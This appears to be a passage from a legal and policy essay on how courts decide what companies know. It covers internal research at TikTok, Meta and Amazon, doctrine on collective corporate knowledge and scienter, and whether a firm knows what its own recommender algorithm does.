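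*States probed TikTok for years* (OPB, 2024) reports that one of TikTok's measures of success for its 60-minute limit was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". TikTok did not count a reduction in screen time as success. Kentucky also alleges that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the limit cut teenagers' use by more than 10%. A 10% cut would have left their average at about 98 minutes, 38 minutes over the limit.

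TikTok told the Associated Press that the complaint quotes outdated documents selectively, and that it stands by its safety features, which it introduced voluntarily. If Kentucky describes the 10% plan accurately, TikTok planned to treat a safety feature's success as a problem, though a company might reasonably want to review a feature that had an unexpectedly large effect.

### A cap on what fighting fraud could cost

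Meta's advertising system chooses ads in an auction and personalizes them, so people who click on scam ads are likely to see more. In late 2024, Meta projected that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods, according to Reuters articles reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but did not give it.

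Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. If the estimates are accurate, there are 19 fraudsters for every honest business among advertisers scored at exactly 95%. The cutoff therefore makes sense if wrongly banning one honest business is as bad as letting 19 fraudsters continue. Meta charged suspected fraudsters below the cutoff more in its ad auction. Stone said that in tests this reduced scam reports and slightly reduced ad revenue. But Meta also earned more from each scam ad that still won. In *DLCA v Meta* (2025), the U.S. Virgin Islands Department of Justice argues that the company was simply charging likely criminals more for access to its customers.

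According to an internal document, Meta also barred the team that vetted suspicious advertisers from taking actions in the first half of 2025 that would cost the company more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million. Revenue lost from honest ads blocked by mistake counted toward that limit. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the manager wrote. Meta estimated that it earned $3.5 billion every six months from just the scam ads with higher legal risk, so the cap was less than 4% of that income. This comparison makes the cap look tighter than it was, because another bidder can buy the space when Meta removes an ad. Stone said that the 0.15% was a figure from a revenue projection and not a hard limit, and that user reports of scam ads had fallen 58% in 18 months.

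A stricter policy had already worked in China. During the second half of 2024, a special team cut banned ads from 19% to 9% of Meta's revenue there. According to a document from that period, the team was asked to "pause" its work because of a change of strategy and "follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, and by mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said that the team was always temporary, and that Zuckerberg did not order its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams everywhere.

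Meta also tested verifying advertisers' identities. In Taiwan and Singapore, which required it, scam ads fell by as much as 29%. Staff estimated that verifying advertisers worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8% of revenue, and the company chose to verify everyone only where the law required it. (Stone said that verification was no "silver bullet" and that verified advertisers now bring in 70% of revenue.) The ad system sent many of the ads blocked in Taiwan to users in other countries, and staff noted that the harm would move with the revenue. This is to be expected from an optimizer whose objective has not changed, because it shifts to the next best source of revenue when engineers close one off.

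### Amazon's warehouse studies

The Senate HELP Committee's *The "Injury-Productivity Trade-off"* (2024), written by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff, describes the same conflict over physical injuries at Amazon. The company tracks how many items each warehouse worker handles and automatically sends disciplinary notices to some of the slowest. In the early months of the pandemic, injury rates fell 40% below their 2019 level, and a team called Project Soteria studied about 423,000 employees to find out why.

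Amazon had paused discipline for slow work that spring and allowed unlimited unpaid leave. The team concluded that the pause had reduced injuries and that workers with more flexible time off were less likely to report one. It recommended extending the pause and offering more time off. Leadership refused both and asked for ideas that would reduce injuries without slowing work or deliveries. The team then looked for ways to maximize items per hour while keeping injuries below a threshold. A threshold set at the current injury rate would allow injuries to continue at that rate. One solution raised the pace for workers who pick items off shelves from 282 an hour to 341 with no increase in injuries, provided that Amazon made several other changes, such as hiring more people.

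A later study, Project Elderwand, estimated that limiting pickers to 1,940 items in a ten-hour shift, down from an average of 2,398, would cut their risk of muscle and joint injuries by 19.1%. The researchers wanted software to impose breaks on anyone working faster than the limit. They proposed a trial that would be judged by how little it disrupted operations, and acknowledged that it would be too small to show whether injuries fell. Amazon did not adopt the limit. A company witness later testified that the software had been unable to enforce it, which is a good reason to fix the software but has little bearing on whether the limit would protect workers.

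Amazon replied that Soteria was unsound, that the company had never used it, and that the Elderwand trial showed that the breaks didn't work. It pointed out that recordable injuries fell 28% between 2019 and 2023 while deliveries got faster. That trend is weak evidence on whether working faster causes injuries, because Amazon itself attributes the faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers, not to faster workers.

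Amazon's economists reviewed Soteria's data and found no significant causal link between speed and injury. They suggested that slower workers might be naturally more prone to injury, which they called "frailty". But they could not follow individuals over time, so they could not tell whether some people were slow because they were already hurt. Soteria also has a weakness, because the pandemic changed many things in the warehouses at once. Without the underlying data, the Senate staff could not resolve the dispute. Amazon could have learned much more by trying the breaks at enough warehouses to count the injuries.

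### What a safety team had to prove

Companies measure engagement continuously but harm only occasionally. Instagram could estimate a change in ad clicks to within a third of a percentage point, while the evidence on well-being came from surveys. Reuters reported in *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) that Project Mercury, Meta's attempt to measure the effect of quitting its apps experimentally, ended after the pilot. When a company considers a fix, it therefore has a precise figure for the loss of engagement but only a disputable estimate of the benefit, so the safety team may look less rigorous even if it is right.

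Launch rules make this worse. Spotify's rule rejects a change if any metric significantly worsens. A rule like that would have blocked hiding like counts on Instagram because it lowered revenue, however much it helped teenagers. Facebook employees told Roose and his colleagues that they often had to show that a fix for misinformation would not hurt growth. A company could require the growth team to show that a profitable feature does no harm, or at least hold the growth team and the team proposing a fix to the same standard of evidence.

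Zuckerberg's decision on cosmetic surgery filters is the clearest example of the burden of proof falling on those who wanted a change. In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, a design executive, proposed banning camera effects that imitate plastic surgery. According to the Massachusetts complaint, other senior managers agreed, and the company consulted 21 outside experts, who were generally worried about the effect on girls and other vulnerable users. In April 2020, the day before a meeting about the proposal, Zuckerberg rejected the ban. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" that they were harmful. If he meant experimental data, he may have been right. But he treated demand as enough reason to keep the filters despite the experts' concerns.

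The people who found the harm also rarely controlled the product. In 2021 Emily Dalton Smith, a Meta vice president of product, wrote that the company's "biggest gap is getting this research into product roadmaps" and that well-being work had received no new funding for 2022. Nick Clegg, whose job was public policy and communications, asked Zuckerberg for more staff in August 2021 and again, for fewer, in November. The finance chief, Susan Li, replied that staffing was too "constrained". In the advertising business, safety staff who wanted to close some accounts running banned ads from China first checked that colleagues responsible for growth would not object. The accounts brought in $2.8 million a month in harmful ads, out of $28 million from the wider group the staff had examined. (Meta told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that it removed many dozens of accounts.)

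As in the example of the three teams, this can happen without anyone wanting users to be hurt. But an executive who both approves the launch rule and sees the test results has less of an excuse.

### Why a rejected fix matters in court

If plaintiffs can show only that the company found a harm, the company can say that nobody knew how to prevent it, or that any remedy would have ruined the product. The plaintiffs then need an expert to propose an alternative design, and the company's expert will testify that it would not have worked. But if the company tested a fix, its own engineers have already built the alternative and run it on real users, so a jury can hear what it cost and what it achieved. A lawyer for a teenager harmed by social comparison could tell the jury that Instagram had a working version without public like counts, and that it cost about 1% of revenue.

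The test also bears on the company's state of mind, because someone has to answer a request to launch, while a memo may go unread. If an executive saw evidence of serious harm, had little to lose by acting, and still refused, a jury could find more than carelessness, which would make punitive damages easier to justify. Refusals can also support deception claims. Massachusetts argues that Meta could not truthfully call young people's well-being its "top priority" after rejecting Daisy and keeping the surgery filters.

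A plaintiff who points to a rejected fix must still connect it to the injury. "Bad for the world" was users' opinion of posts, and a lawyer would struggle to use it as evidence that the News Feed made a particular child ill. The Daisy slide on overall well-being would help Meta, because it suggests that the alternative might not have prevented the plaintiff's injury. A company may also have had good reason to reject a fix, for example because it would have silenced honest publishers or banned honest advertisers.

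Amazon won a case in which Soteria was part of the evidence. Washington State had cited the company for ergonomic hazards, including one alleged willful violation. After six weeks of testimony, some of it about the flaws in Soteria, a judge threw out the citations and found that the state had not proved the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision survived an appeal. The case concerned workplace citations, not a suit by an injured worker, but plaintiffs elsewhere also have to prove that a danger existed before a company's refusal to fix it can count against the company.

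## When does the law treat a company as knowing something?

A company's refusal to fix a danger looks worst when the company knew about it. But a company has no mind, so courts need a rule for deciding what it knew. American courts usually start with what an employee knew and attribute that knowledge to the company, a step called imputation. If a researcher finds that 8% of users are harmed under Policy A, courts generally treat the company as knowing it too, even if no executive has read the figure.

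### When an employee's knowledge counts

For an employee's knowledge of a fact to count as the company's, the employee must have known it as part of the job. Under ordinary agency law, the fact must also matter to that employee's duties, because employers rely on their staff to report what the business needs to know. A finding about teenagers' sleep clearly matters to a well-being researcher's duties but not to a payroll clerk's. Courts generally treat the employer as knowing the finding even if the researcher failed to report it.

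Imputation can also fail when an employee is working against the company. In the Seventh Circuit's *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008), Judge Richard Posner imagined an employee who embezzles tens of millions of dollars and hides the theft, causing the company to overstate its assets to investors. The company would not be guilty of fraud, even if the employee's superiors were careless, because the thief was not trying to further its goals. This exception would rarely help a company whose product hurts people, because engineers who increase the time users spend on it are doing what their employer wants.

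These rules work well if one employee knows everything that matters. They are much less help if the knowledge is scattered.

### The Bank of New England

James McDonough was a regular customer at one branch of the Bank of New England. On 31 occasions between May 1983 and July 1984, he handed a teller two to four checks at once, each for less than $10,000, and received a single sum of cash above $10,000. Federal rules required banks to report any cash transaction above $10,000 within 15 days. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after receiving a grand jury subpoena. Prosecutors charged the bank with willfully failing to report them, a felony if the failures were part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year.

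The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts. It acquitted McDonough, and also two former head tellers accused of aiding the failures. The bank appealed, and in the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987) the judges upheld the conviction. (The federal appeals courts are called circuits. Most cover a region, and a ruling by one does not bind the others.)

The trial judge had told jurors they could find that the bank knew about its reporting duty if a single employee knew the rule, or if several employees each knew part of it and the parts together made up the whole. She said that if employees A, B and C each knew a different facet of the requirement, "the bank knows them all". The bank objected that jurors could then convict it for "negligently maintaining a poor communications network". The appeals judges rejected this objection, reasoning that large companies divide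 their work into small components and that a company should not be able to plead innocence because no single employee had put the pieces together.

To convict, the jury had to find that the bank acted willfully as well as with knowledge. The trial judge said the bank acted willfully if one of its employees did, or if its failure to file resulted from "flagrant organizational indifference". To decide whether the bank was indifferent, jurors could consider whether it taught its staff the law and checked that they followed it, and how it responded to warnings. Jurors could add up what different employees knew, but they could not find willfulness just by combining the knowledge of innocent employees.

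The evidence was strong on both points. A May 1983 memo required all branch managers and head tellers to report multiple transactions that totaled more than $10,000 in a day, and an auditor had discussed the rule with both head tellers. Staff speculated that McDonough was a bookie. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers, Patricia Murphy, knew his withdrawals had to be reported and once chose not to file a report because he was "a good customer".

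### How much did the case decide?

On the broad reading, courts may add up what a company's employees know without limit. Most scholars read the case this way, according to Elliott in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, a student essay from the University of Chicago. Elliott also shows the problem with this reading, which is that a tax firm could be found to have knowingly filed a false return when the employee who filed it didn't realize it contained false information. It would be enough that a colleague who was out sick that day knew about the error.

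In a 1997 article, Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein read the doctrine more narrowly, limiting it to companies that avoided knowing. The bank arguably fits, since staff who suspected McDonough never asked whether his withdrawals were reportable. Elliott thinks this reading contradicts itself, because the employees already have the information, so the company would have to know the facts and avoid knowing them at the same time. That objection is probably weaker than it looks, because one person can avoid learning what another person knows. A vice president who tells researchers to stop sending reports is avoiding knowledge in the ordinary sense. The narrow reading is harder to apply to a company where nobody made such a decision and the information was simply never passed on.

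Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), lawyers who defend companies, go further in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*. They argue that the First Circuit did not really rely on collective knowledge, because it had evidence that Murphy both knew about the duty and intended to break it. The judges did rely on that evidence, but the jury had acquitted Murphy, and the judges also called the instruction "not only proper but necessary" for a company organized like the bank. Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can say whether they relied on collective knowledge.

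The case is a weaker example of scattered knowledge than Elliott's account suggests. According to the court's opinion, a single teller handed McDonough the whole sum on each visit. Elliott writes that he went to different tellers, so that none of them saw the total.

The bank also had a specific legal duty to file a form. Nyquist and her colleagues find a similar legal duty in several older cases about trucking companies, in which employees knew about safety rules and ignored them. Courts in those cases also treated plain indifference to the rules as willful. These cases are very different from one in which a company's researchers found a harm that no statute required anyone to report.

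### Judges who refused to add

Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC) advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on standards for recycling slightly radioactive material. It repeatedly certified that it had no conflicts of interest while working for contractors on a project to recycle such material. The government sued under the False Claims Act, which penalizes companies that knowingly submit false claims for federal money. At trial, the judge told jurors to combine what all the employees knew into "one collective pool of information". The jury found 60 false claims and 17 false statements, and the government won about $6.5 million.

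In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), the D.C. Circuit threw out the False Claims Act verdict and sent those claims back for a new trial. The jury instruction allowed jurors to find that SAIC acted knowingly even if they believed that no individual knew, or was reckless in not knowing, about both the government contract and the conflicting work. They could do so even if they thought the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court considered this negligence "by another name", and the Act requires more than negligence.

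The objection to combining what different employees know is a good one. In a company with 10,000 employees, somebody probably has information that contradicts almost anything a spokesperson says. If courts may add all of it together, nearly every false statement by a large company counts as a knowing one.

But the judges left plaintiffs another route, because the False Claims Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard as knowledge. Congress wrote it that way partly out of worry about executives who insulate themselves from what their subordinates do. If a company's structure kept it from learning that its claims were false, a plaintiff can use that structure as evidence, and jurors may conclude that the company was reckless or chose not to know. Adam Mosseri's testimony that employees had limited his exposure to data on teen safety is the kind of evidence a plaintiff would look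 for under a rule like this, though it would matter a lot who set the limit and why.

The Fourth Circuit has also refused to combine "innocent" pieces of knowledge, but it didn't want to require one employee to hold every piece. Nyquist and colleagues quote its concern that companies would then set up "segregated 'certifying' offices" whose staff did nothing except sign certifications. A communications team that never sees any research looks a lot like one of those offices.

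### What the cigarette companies' executives knew

Judges are even more reluctant to combine different employees' states of mind to establish the one that fraud requires. In the government's racketeering case against Philip Morris and other cigarette makers, the D.C. Circuit (2009) wrote that it was "dubious" about collective intent, the idea that a company can intend to defraud when none of its employees does. It did not have to decide the question because it found enough evidence of individual executives' intent.

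Some of that evidence was direct, such as a Philip Morris lawyer's 1977 warning to the company's president that a jointly funded research project had concluded that cigarette smoke causes emphysema. But the judges also allowed courts to infer intent to defraud from indirect evidence, which matters more for the social media cases. If company research repeatedly finds that smoking is addictive, internal memos repeatedly acknowledge it, and a senior executive then publicly denies it, a court may infer that he intended to defraud, even without proof that the memos reached him. The judges added that when knowledge is so pervasive, the executive is at least reckless.

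This is probably the most useful precedent for plaintiffs with many internal studies, because it lets them connect the research team to the person who made the statement. It also has limits. Scientists, executives and marketing staff at Philip Morris all accepted that nicotine was the main cause of addiction, and the industry's statements flatly contradicted this. A handful of surveys that most of the company never read would be much weaker evidence, and a promise to put safety first is vaguer than a denial that cigarettes are addictive.

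### Whose state of mind makes a statement fraudulent?

Judges have worked out the most detailed rules in lawsuits by investors, who must show that a company deceived them with scienter. The Supreme Court has never said how to find scienter in a company. *Structural Scienter* (Erickson, 2024) sorts the appeals courts into three groups. The Fourth, Fifth, Seventh and Eleventh Circuits broadly require an individual whose state of mind they can impute to the company. The Second and Ninth have been open to collective scienter, though as of the article neither had relied on it to let a case proceed. The Sixth gives special weight to senior managers.

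Tellabs, which made equipment for fiber-optic networks, told investors that demand for its main product was strong. According to the complaint, it was flooding customers with millions of dollars' worth of units they had not ordered. Tellabs also said that a new model was "available now", but shipped none during the period covered by the lawsuit. The Seventh Circuit held that a court should look at the state of mind of the officials who made or approved a statement, or supplied information for it, not at the combined knowledge of all employees. If a clerk accidentally overstates earnings and the chief executive repeats the figure in good faith, nobody has committed fraud. But these were the company's most important products, and Judge Posner found it very hard to believe that no senior manager involved in the statements knew they were false.

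He added that investors do not always have to name the guilty person at the start of a case. If General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs and the true number was zero, someone who approved the announcement must have known it was false.

The Second Circuit's *Teamsters Local 445 Freight Division Pension Fund v. Dynex Capital Inc.* (2008) adopted this example and distinguished between what investors must allege to begin a lawsuit and what they must prove to win it. They need only allege facts that strongly suggest that someone whose intent counts as the company's acted with scienter, but to win they must prove that an actual person did. So even in a court that is open to collective scienter, plaintiffs cannot win by combining what several innocent employees knew.

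The investors in Dynex alleged that the company had misled buyers of bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes, and that its executives had access to data on defaults and repossessions that would have revealed the truth. They lost at that stage because the judges held that access to raw data was not enough. The investors had to identify specific reports, and they had not even alleged that anyone had compiled the data into reports showing the problem. If other courts apply the same reasoning, a written finding of harm is much better evidence of what a company knew than the logs of a ranking system. A plaintiff could cite a researcher's dated slide deck with the finding "8% of users harmed" and a list of recipients as a specific report.

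In *Ansfield v. Omnicare, Inc.* (2014), the Sixth Circuit affirmed the dismissal of investors' claims over Omnicare's statements about complying with Medicare and Medicaid rules, and narrowed its own earlier language on corporate scienter. Under the new test, described in Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Adopts a “Middle Ground” Formulation* (2014), the people whose knowledge counts are the speaker and anyone who authorized, prepared, reviewed or supplied information for the statement. Senior managers and directors also count if they ratified or tolerated the false statement afterward. Burr & Forman's *Sixth Circuit Narrows Collective-Knowledge For PSLRA Scienter* (2014) summarizes the test as requiring a reasonably close connection between the knowledge and the statement. A researcher's knowledge of the truth would not normally count if the researcher had no part in what the company told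 the public.

### Federal prosecutors step back

In December 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche and Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's Criminal Division, said prosecutors should generally seek a criminal resolution against a company only when they could also charge an individual whose conduct counts as the company's. Galeotti acknowledged there might be exceptions. Six months earlier, he had said foreign bribery cases should focus on individual misconduct rather than "collective knowledge theories".

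Nyquist and colleagues, who practice at the law firm Covington & Burling, welcome the change on behalf of potential defendants but doubt that it will matter much, because courts had already kept the doctrine narrow. Their example is the prosecution of the utility Pacific Gas and Electric. In 2015 a federal judge in California let an indictment stand after prosecutors had told the grand jury that it could consider the actions of all the company's employees together. At trial, however, the judge required jurors to find that a particular employee had acted willfully.

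The policy could still have a perverse effect, because the more finely a company divides its information, the less likely prosecutors are to find one employee they can charge. Nyquist and her colleagues seem aware of this, since they warn companies against appearing to exploit silos. The policy also may not last, and it doesn't bind states. Massachusetts courts let prosecutors combine what different employees know when a crime requires only knowledge, but not when it requires intent or recklessness.

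### The three teams again

In the earlier example, the research, ranking and communications teams each didn't know what the others knew. Whether the company "knew" about the harm depends on the legal claim against it.

| Claim | State of mind required | Whose knowledge counts | Can courts add it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Should have foreseen the harm | Employees whose work covered it, plus what a careful company would have found out | Rarely matters |
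| Failure to warn | Knew or should have known of the danger | The same | Rarely matters |
| Consumer deception | Often none | Often nobody's | Matters only if the statute requires knowledge |
| Fraud | Knew the statement was false, or was reckless about it | People who made, approved or contributed to the statement, and in some courts senior managers who let it stand | Generally not |
| Crime of willfulness | Knew of a legal duty and meant to break it, or in some cases was plainly indifferent to it | An employee who acted willfully, or sometimes the organization as a whole | Knowledge sometimes, intent generally not |

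For negligence and failure to warn, the law attributes the research team's knowledge to the company under ordinary imputation rules. Even if it didn't, the "should have known" standard would have mostly the same effect as combining what different employees knew, because it holds the company to what it would have known if its employees had passed on important information as they should.

Consumer deception often needs no proof of anybody's knowledge, though knowledge may still affect the size of a penalty.

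The division of labor protects the company mainly against fraud claims. Under the approach in Tellabs or Omnicare, a court would consider the state of mind of the people who had a part in the statement to parents, and those people believed it. A plaintiff could cite Philip Morris to argue that awareness of the harm was pervasive, but in this example only one team knew about it.

A small change in the facts could reverse that result. Suppose the head of research emails the 8% figure to the head of communications, who approves the same statement the following month. One person then knows about the finding and is responsible for the statement, so the plaintiff doesn't need to combine what different employees knew. The same would be true if a researcher had checked the draft and said nothing to help the company. This is why lawyers in these cases work so hard to find out who received which slides.

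Real disputes are often closer to this second version. According to the school districts, results from Facebook's 2018 survey on problematic use went to Mark Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg. In 2021 Arturo Béjar emailed his findings to four senior executives. Plaintiffs who can prove facts like these can identify a specific person who received the findings, but they must still show that the person had a part in a later statement and that the statement was false.

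Crimes that require willfulness fit the example worst. The Bank of New England had to file a report, and its staff knew the rule. Nobody in the three teams has ignored a specific legal duty of that kind, so combining what they know would not show that the company knowingly ignored one.

### Should courts look at the system instead?

Scholars who want to reform these rules mostly agree that searching for one guilty employee rewards companies that keep their employees from sharing information, but they disagree about what to look for instead.

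Erickson wants courts in investor cases to keep the traditional rules but treat a company's structure and compliance efforts as evidence of its intent. She argues that a structure that blocks information helps a company twice, because it encourages fraud and ensures that no speaker has a guilty state of mind. She takes the idea partly from federal sentencing guidelines, under which a convicted organization's compliance program affects its "culpability score". She aims to make companies bear the full social cost of their conduct, so that they spend the right amount on preventing fraud.

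If courts treat a poor corporate structure as intent, they risk punishing mismanagement as fraud. Such structures usually result from thrift, habit or rapid growth rather than a plan to deceive people. A barrier to sharing information can also have a good reason, such as protecting the privacy of teenagers who answered a survey. Judges would also have to distinguish a real compliance program from one that is documented but mostly not followed.

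Elliott borrows from management cybernetics, the study of how organizations regulate themselves. In his example, a thermostat controls the heater in a squirrel cage by sorting a wide range of temperatures into "too hot" and "too cold" and discarding the rest of the information. Every company has to discard information too, and Elliott asks whether it discards something the law requires it to act on. If it does, the jury may add up what the employees knew to show that the company had the information it needed but had not built a system to use it. The tax firm with the sick employee would escape liability if the mistake was out of line with its policies and with how it usually carried them out.

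This fits automated ranking fairly well, because a launch test that measures minutes, revenue and crashes discards information about injury just as the thermostat discards the exact temperature. But Elliott's test is easiest to apply where a specific regulation sets out what a company must detect. For general crimes such as fraud, he suggests comparing the company with others in its industry, which would help little if every large platform ranks posts by engagement. A company can also build an inadequate system without knowing it, so the D.C. Circuit's objection that this amounts to liability for negligence applies here too.

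The law professor Mihailis Diamantis would rely even less on what individual employees know. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), he argued that jurors should look at a company as a whole and infer its state of mind from its conduct, much as they do with a person. This points toward a functional test, under which a company knows a fact if the information plays the same role in the company that knowledge plays in a person, such as guiding plans and decisions. The test would work well when a company develops a fix and then rejects it. If a company builds a version of Instagram without public like counts because its research links those counts to social comparison, it is acting as if it knows about the link, and it matters little which employee knew.

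The test is harder to apply to a finding that everyone ignored. If information counts as knowledge only when it guides decisions, a company that ignores its own research would be treated as not knowing what it found, which seems wrong. If information counts whenever the company could have used it, the test comes close to "should have known", and requiring actual knowledge for a crime or fraud claim would lose much of its meaning. Jurors who already know that people were hurt may also be too quick to infer knowledge from the company's actions.

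The D.C. Circuit's approach in the SAIC case seems the most workable of these options for claims where recklessness is enough. Jurors can consider how a company routes its research, who decided to keep it from whom, and whether anyone objected, but they still have to conclude that the company was reckless or deliberately ignorant. This approach would probably apply to an executive who arranged not to see the research, but not to a company where an email failed to reach the right person.

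### Claims against executives personally

The law imputes employees' knowledge to the company, but it does not impute the company's knowledge to its executives. A chief executive does not become personally liable for fraud merely because researchers several levels below had a worrying result.

In 2024, in the federal social media litigation, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims that sought to hold Mark Zuckerberg personally responsible for concealing the risks of Meta's platforms. Because controlling the company was not enough to make him liable, the plaintiffs had to allege specifically that he had directed the concealment or taken part in it, and she found that they had not. Meta remained a defendant, and the plaintiffs could still use what Zuckerberg knew as evidence of what the company knew.

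## Does a company know what its own algorithm does?

In the disputes described so far, somebody at the company usually knew the important facts, even if that person wasn't the one who needed to know them. But a recommender that learns from data can start doing harm before anybody at the company knows. Suppose a video app trains its recommender to maximize watch time, and the system learns that teenagers who linger on sad videos late at night stay longer if the next video is about dieting. The training process adjusted millions of numbers until the predictions improved, and no engineer wrote a rule about dieting or distress. Months later, a research team spots the pattern and writes a report, but nobody who works on ranking reads it.

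In a negligence claim about the period after the report, American courts generally treat the company as knowing what its researchers knew. It is less clear what the company knew in the months before the report, or whether it did anything worse than act carelessly if the people running the recommender had no idea what it was doing. Judges and scholars have suggested four approaches: examining the programmer's state of mind, inferring the company's state of mind from its systems, treating the algorithm's conduct as the company's own, and dropping the question of knowledge altogether.

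### What the programmer knew

In April 2017 a program belonging to B2C2, a trading company, sold ether on Quoine's exchange at about 10 bitcoin per ether, far above the market price. Quoine had failed to make necessary changes to several critical systems, so its platform closed out some customers' positions by automatically buying ether at the best price available. That was a fallback price that B2C2's programmer, Mr Boonen, had set for times when the exchange's order book was nearly empty. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued in court that B2C2 had known, or should have known, that the buyers were making a mistake.

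Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades until the next morning, so the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) looked at what Boonen, the programmer, had known. The majority reasoned that a deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, does only what its programmer set it to do. Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and he did not know about Quoine's glitches, so Quoine lost.

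The best argument for this approach is that it ties blame to what a person actually thought. If the programmer, or whoever is running the program, later discovers the mistake and lets the program continue in order to profit from it, the court will count that knowledge too. For the dieting videos, the date of the report therefore matters. But a company runs the recommender, so a court would still have to decide which employees' knowledge counts as the company's.

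The majority also said that programmers "are not expected to be prophets", and need only have had the type of mistake in mind. A teenager's lawyer could argue by analogy that it is enough if the ranking engineers knew a system rewarded for watch time would find some users' weaknesses, even if they didn't foresee dieting videos. But most ranking engineers probably know this in the abstract, so a court would have to decide how specific their foresight must be.

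Lord Mance, dissenting, thought the majority had left out the most important evidence. As soon as B2C2 saw the trades, it emailed Quoine about a "major Quoine database breakdown". He would have asked what Boonen would have believed if he had known what was happening at the time. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," he wrote, and companies should not have to accept the results of an obvious malfunction because they delegated a job to a computer. For a recommender, his question would be roughly whether a person who chose the videos by hand and could see the teenager's history would have noticed that something was wrong.

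This was a contract case involving a simple program. The trial judge had warned that the law would need to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". A Singapore law article, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, distinguishes AI systems by whether they are deterministic, and describes deterministic ones as applying pre-programmed rules. Determinism is probably the wrong test, because the majority's method depends on somebody having chosen the rule the program follows. A trained ranking model can be deterministic, giving the same scores whenever it gets the same inputs, even though no programmer chose its rule.

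### Reading the company's mind from its systems

The Australian law professor Elise Bant argues in *Catching the corporate conscience* that searching for a guilty individual is a mistake from the start. A company has no natural mind or memory, so it uses systems, policies and practices to make decisions and to act consistently as staff come and go. Under her theory of "systems intentionality", those systems both reveal and embody the company's state of mind. A court can therefore infer what the company intended from what the system is built to do and what it does in practice.

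She illustrates this with a cook who follows a cake recipe and gets pancakes. The first few times, this may be a mistake. If the cook keeps following the same steps and starts charging for the pancakes, the cook means to make pancakes, whatever the recipe is called. A company likewise knows whatever it has to know for its system to work. It may be reckless if it unreasonably continues to run a system that has obvious risks or keeps causing harm, without checking or correcting the results.

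Her main automated example is the financial group AMP, which from 2015 to 2019 charged dead customers for life insurance and financial advice. The software deducted fees indefinitely, and AMP had no working process for stopping it. Bant argues that this was no "systems error", because the software did what AMP had set it to do, and an insurer knows that customers die. Once somebody had notified AMP and it kept the software running, she considers the inference that it intended the wrongful charges "irresistible". (She was writing while the Australian regulator's civil case was still pending. The regulator had dropped its criminal case on prosecutors' advice.)

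In 2024, Australia's highest court partly adopted this approach in *Productivity Partners Pty Ltd v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission*. According to the court's official summary, Captain Cook College offered online courses with fees lent by the government, and it removed safeguards from its enrolment process although it knew the risk that unsuitable people, or people who didn't realize they had enrolled, would still be enrolled when the fees fell due. The college's profits rose from $326,000 to $18.9 million, according to Shepparton News (2024). All seven judges ruled against the college. The law firm JWS (2024) reports that they held its system of conduct unconscionable, which Australian consumer law forbids.

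The judges agreed on the result, but not all of them relied on Bant's theory. Justice Gordon cited her work and wrote that corporations "'think' and act through systems". Justice Edelman reached a similar position separately and called it "systems liability". Bant (2025), in *Rethinking Corporate Groups*, says it is "arguable" that Justices Steward and Beech-Jones endorsed the relevant part of Gordon's analysis. Ben Chester Cheong says more firmly that they supported it. Their support would bring the total to four of the seven judges, though Bant calls the endorsement "partial and constrained".

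The case is also weaker support for applying the theory to machine learning than it may seem, because some of the people involved knew what was happening. People at the college deliberately removed the safeguards, and the court held that the chief operating officer of its parent company was knowingly concerned in the breach. The statute also covers more than deliberate harm. In *High Court of Australia rules on corporate systems unconscionability*, the law firm Sparke Helmore advises clients that if a company's system created a foreseeable risk that materialized, it doesn't matter whether the company intended it to.

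The main difficulty with a recommender is deciding how to describe what it does. It keeps people watching, which is legal, but a narrower description is that it shows dieting videos to distressed teenagers. Bant acknowledges that choosing the level of description is a problem, and it matters a lot here because the narrow outcome may be a tiny share of what the system does. The pancake example also makes the question look easier than it is, because a cook can see the pancakes, while a company that measures only minutes watched may see nothing wrong. Some companies that never check have chosen not to care, as Bant could reply, but others never thought to check, which is negligence.

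### Treating the algorithm's conduct as the company's

In 2015 a robot at an American car parts plant entered an area where it should not have been and killed an employee, Wanda Holbrook. Her husband sued five robotics companies. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Diamantis, 2021) explains that he had to find someone's earlier careless act that had led to her death, and could not simply say that one of the companies had killed her.

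Diamantis wants courts to treat an algorithm's actions as the company's own if the company controls the algorithm and benefits from it. Companies are liable for their employees for similar reasons, since they profit from the work and are in the best position to correct it. The argument is strong when the algorithm is a recommender, because the company trains it, runs it and can change it at any time. The proposal also avoids making the algorithm a legal person, which would be pointless because an algorithm has no money to pay a fine and no body to imprison.

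Most claims require a mental state as well as an act. To establish the mental state, Diamantis relies on his earlier proposal that courts infer a guilty state of mind from patterns of injurious conduct, whether people or algorithms caused them. If thousands of distressed teenagers received similar videos, a court could infer that the company knew. The objection is that an optimizer produces regular patterns even when nobody understands them. A person who repeats a harmful act many times has many chances to notice, whereas a recommender may repeat it a million times in an afternoon, before anybody at the company has had a chance to look. The inference is much stronger if the pattern lasted for months and was easy to see in the data.

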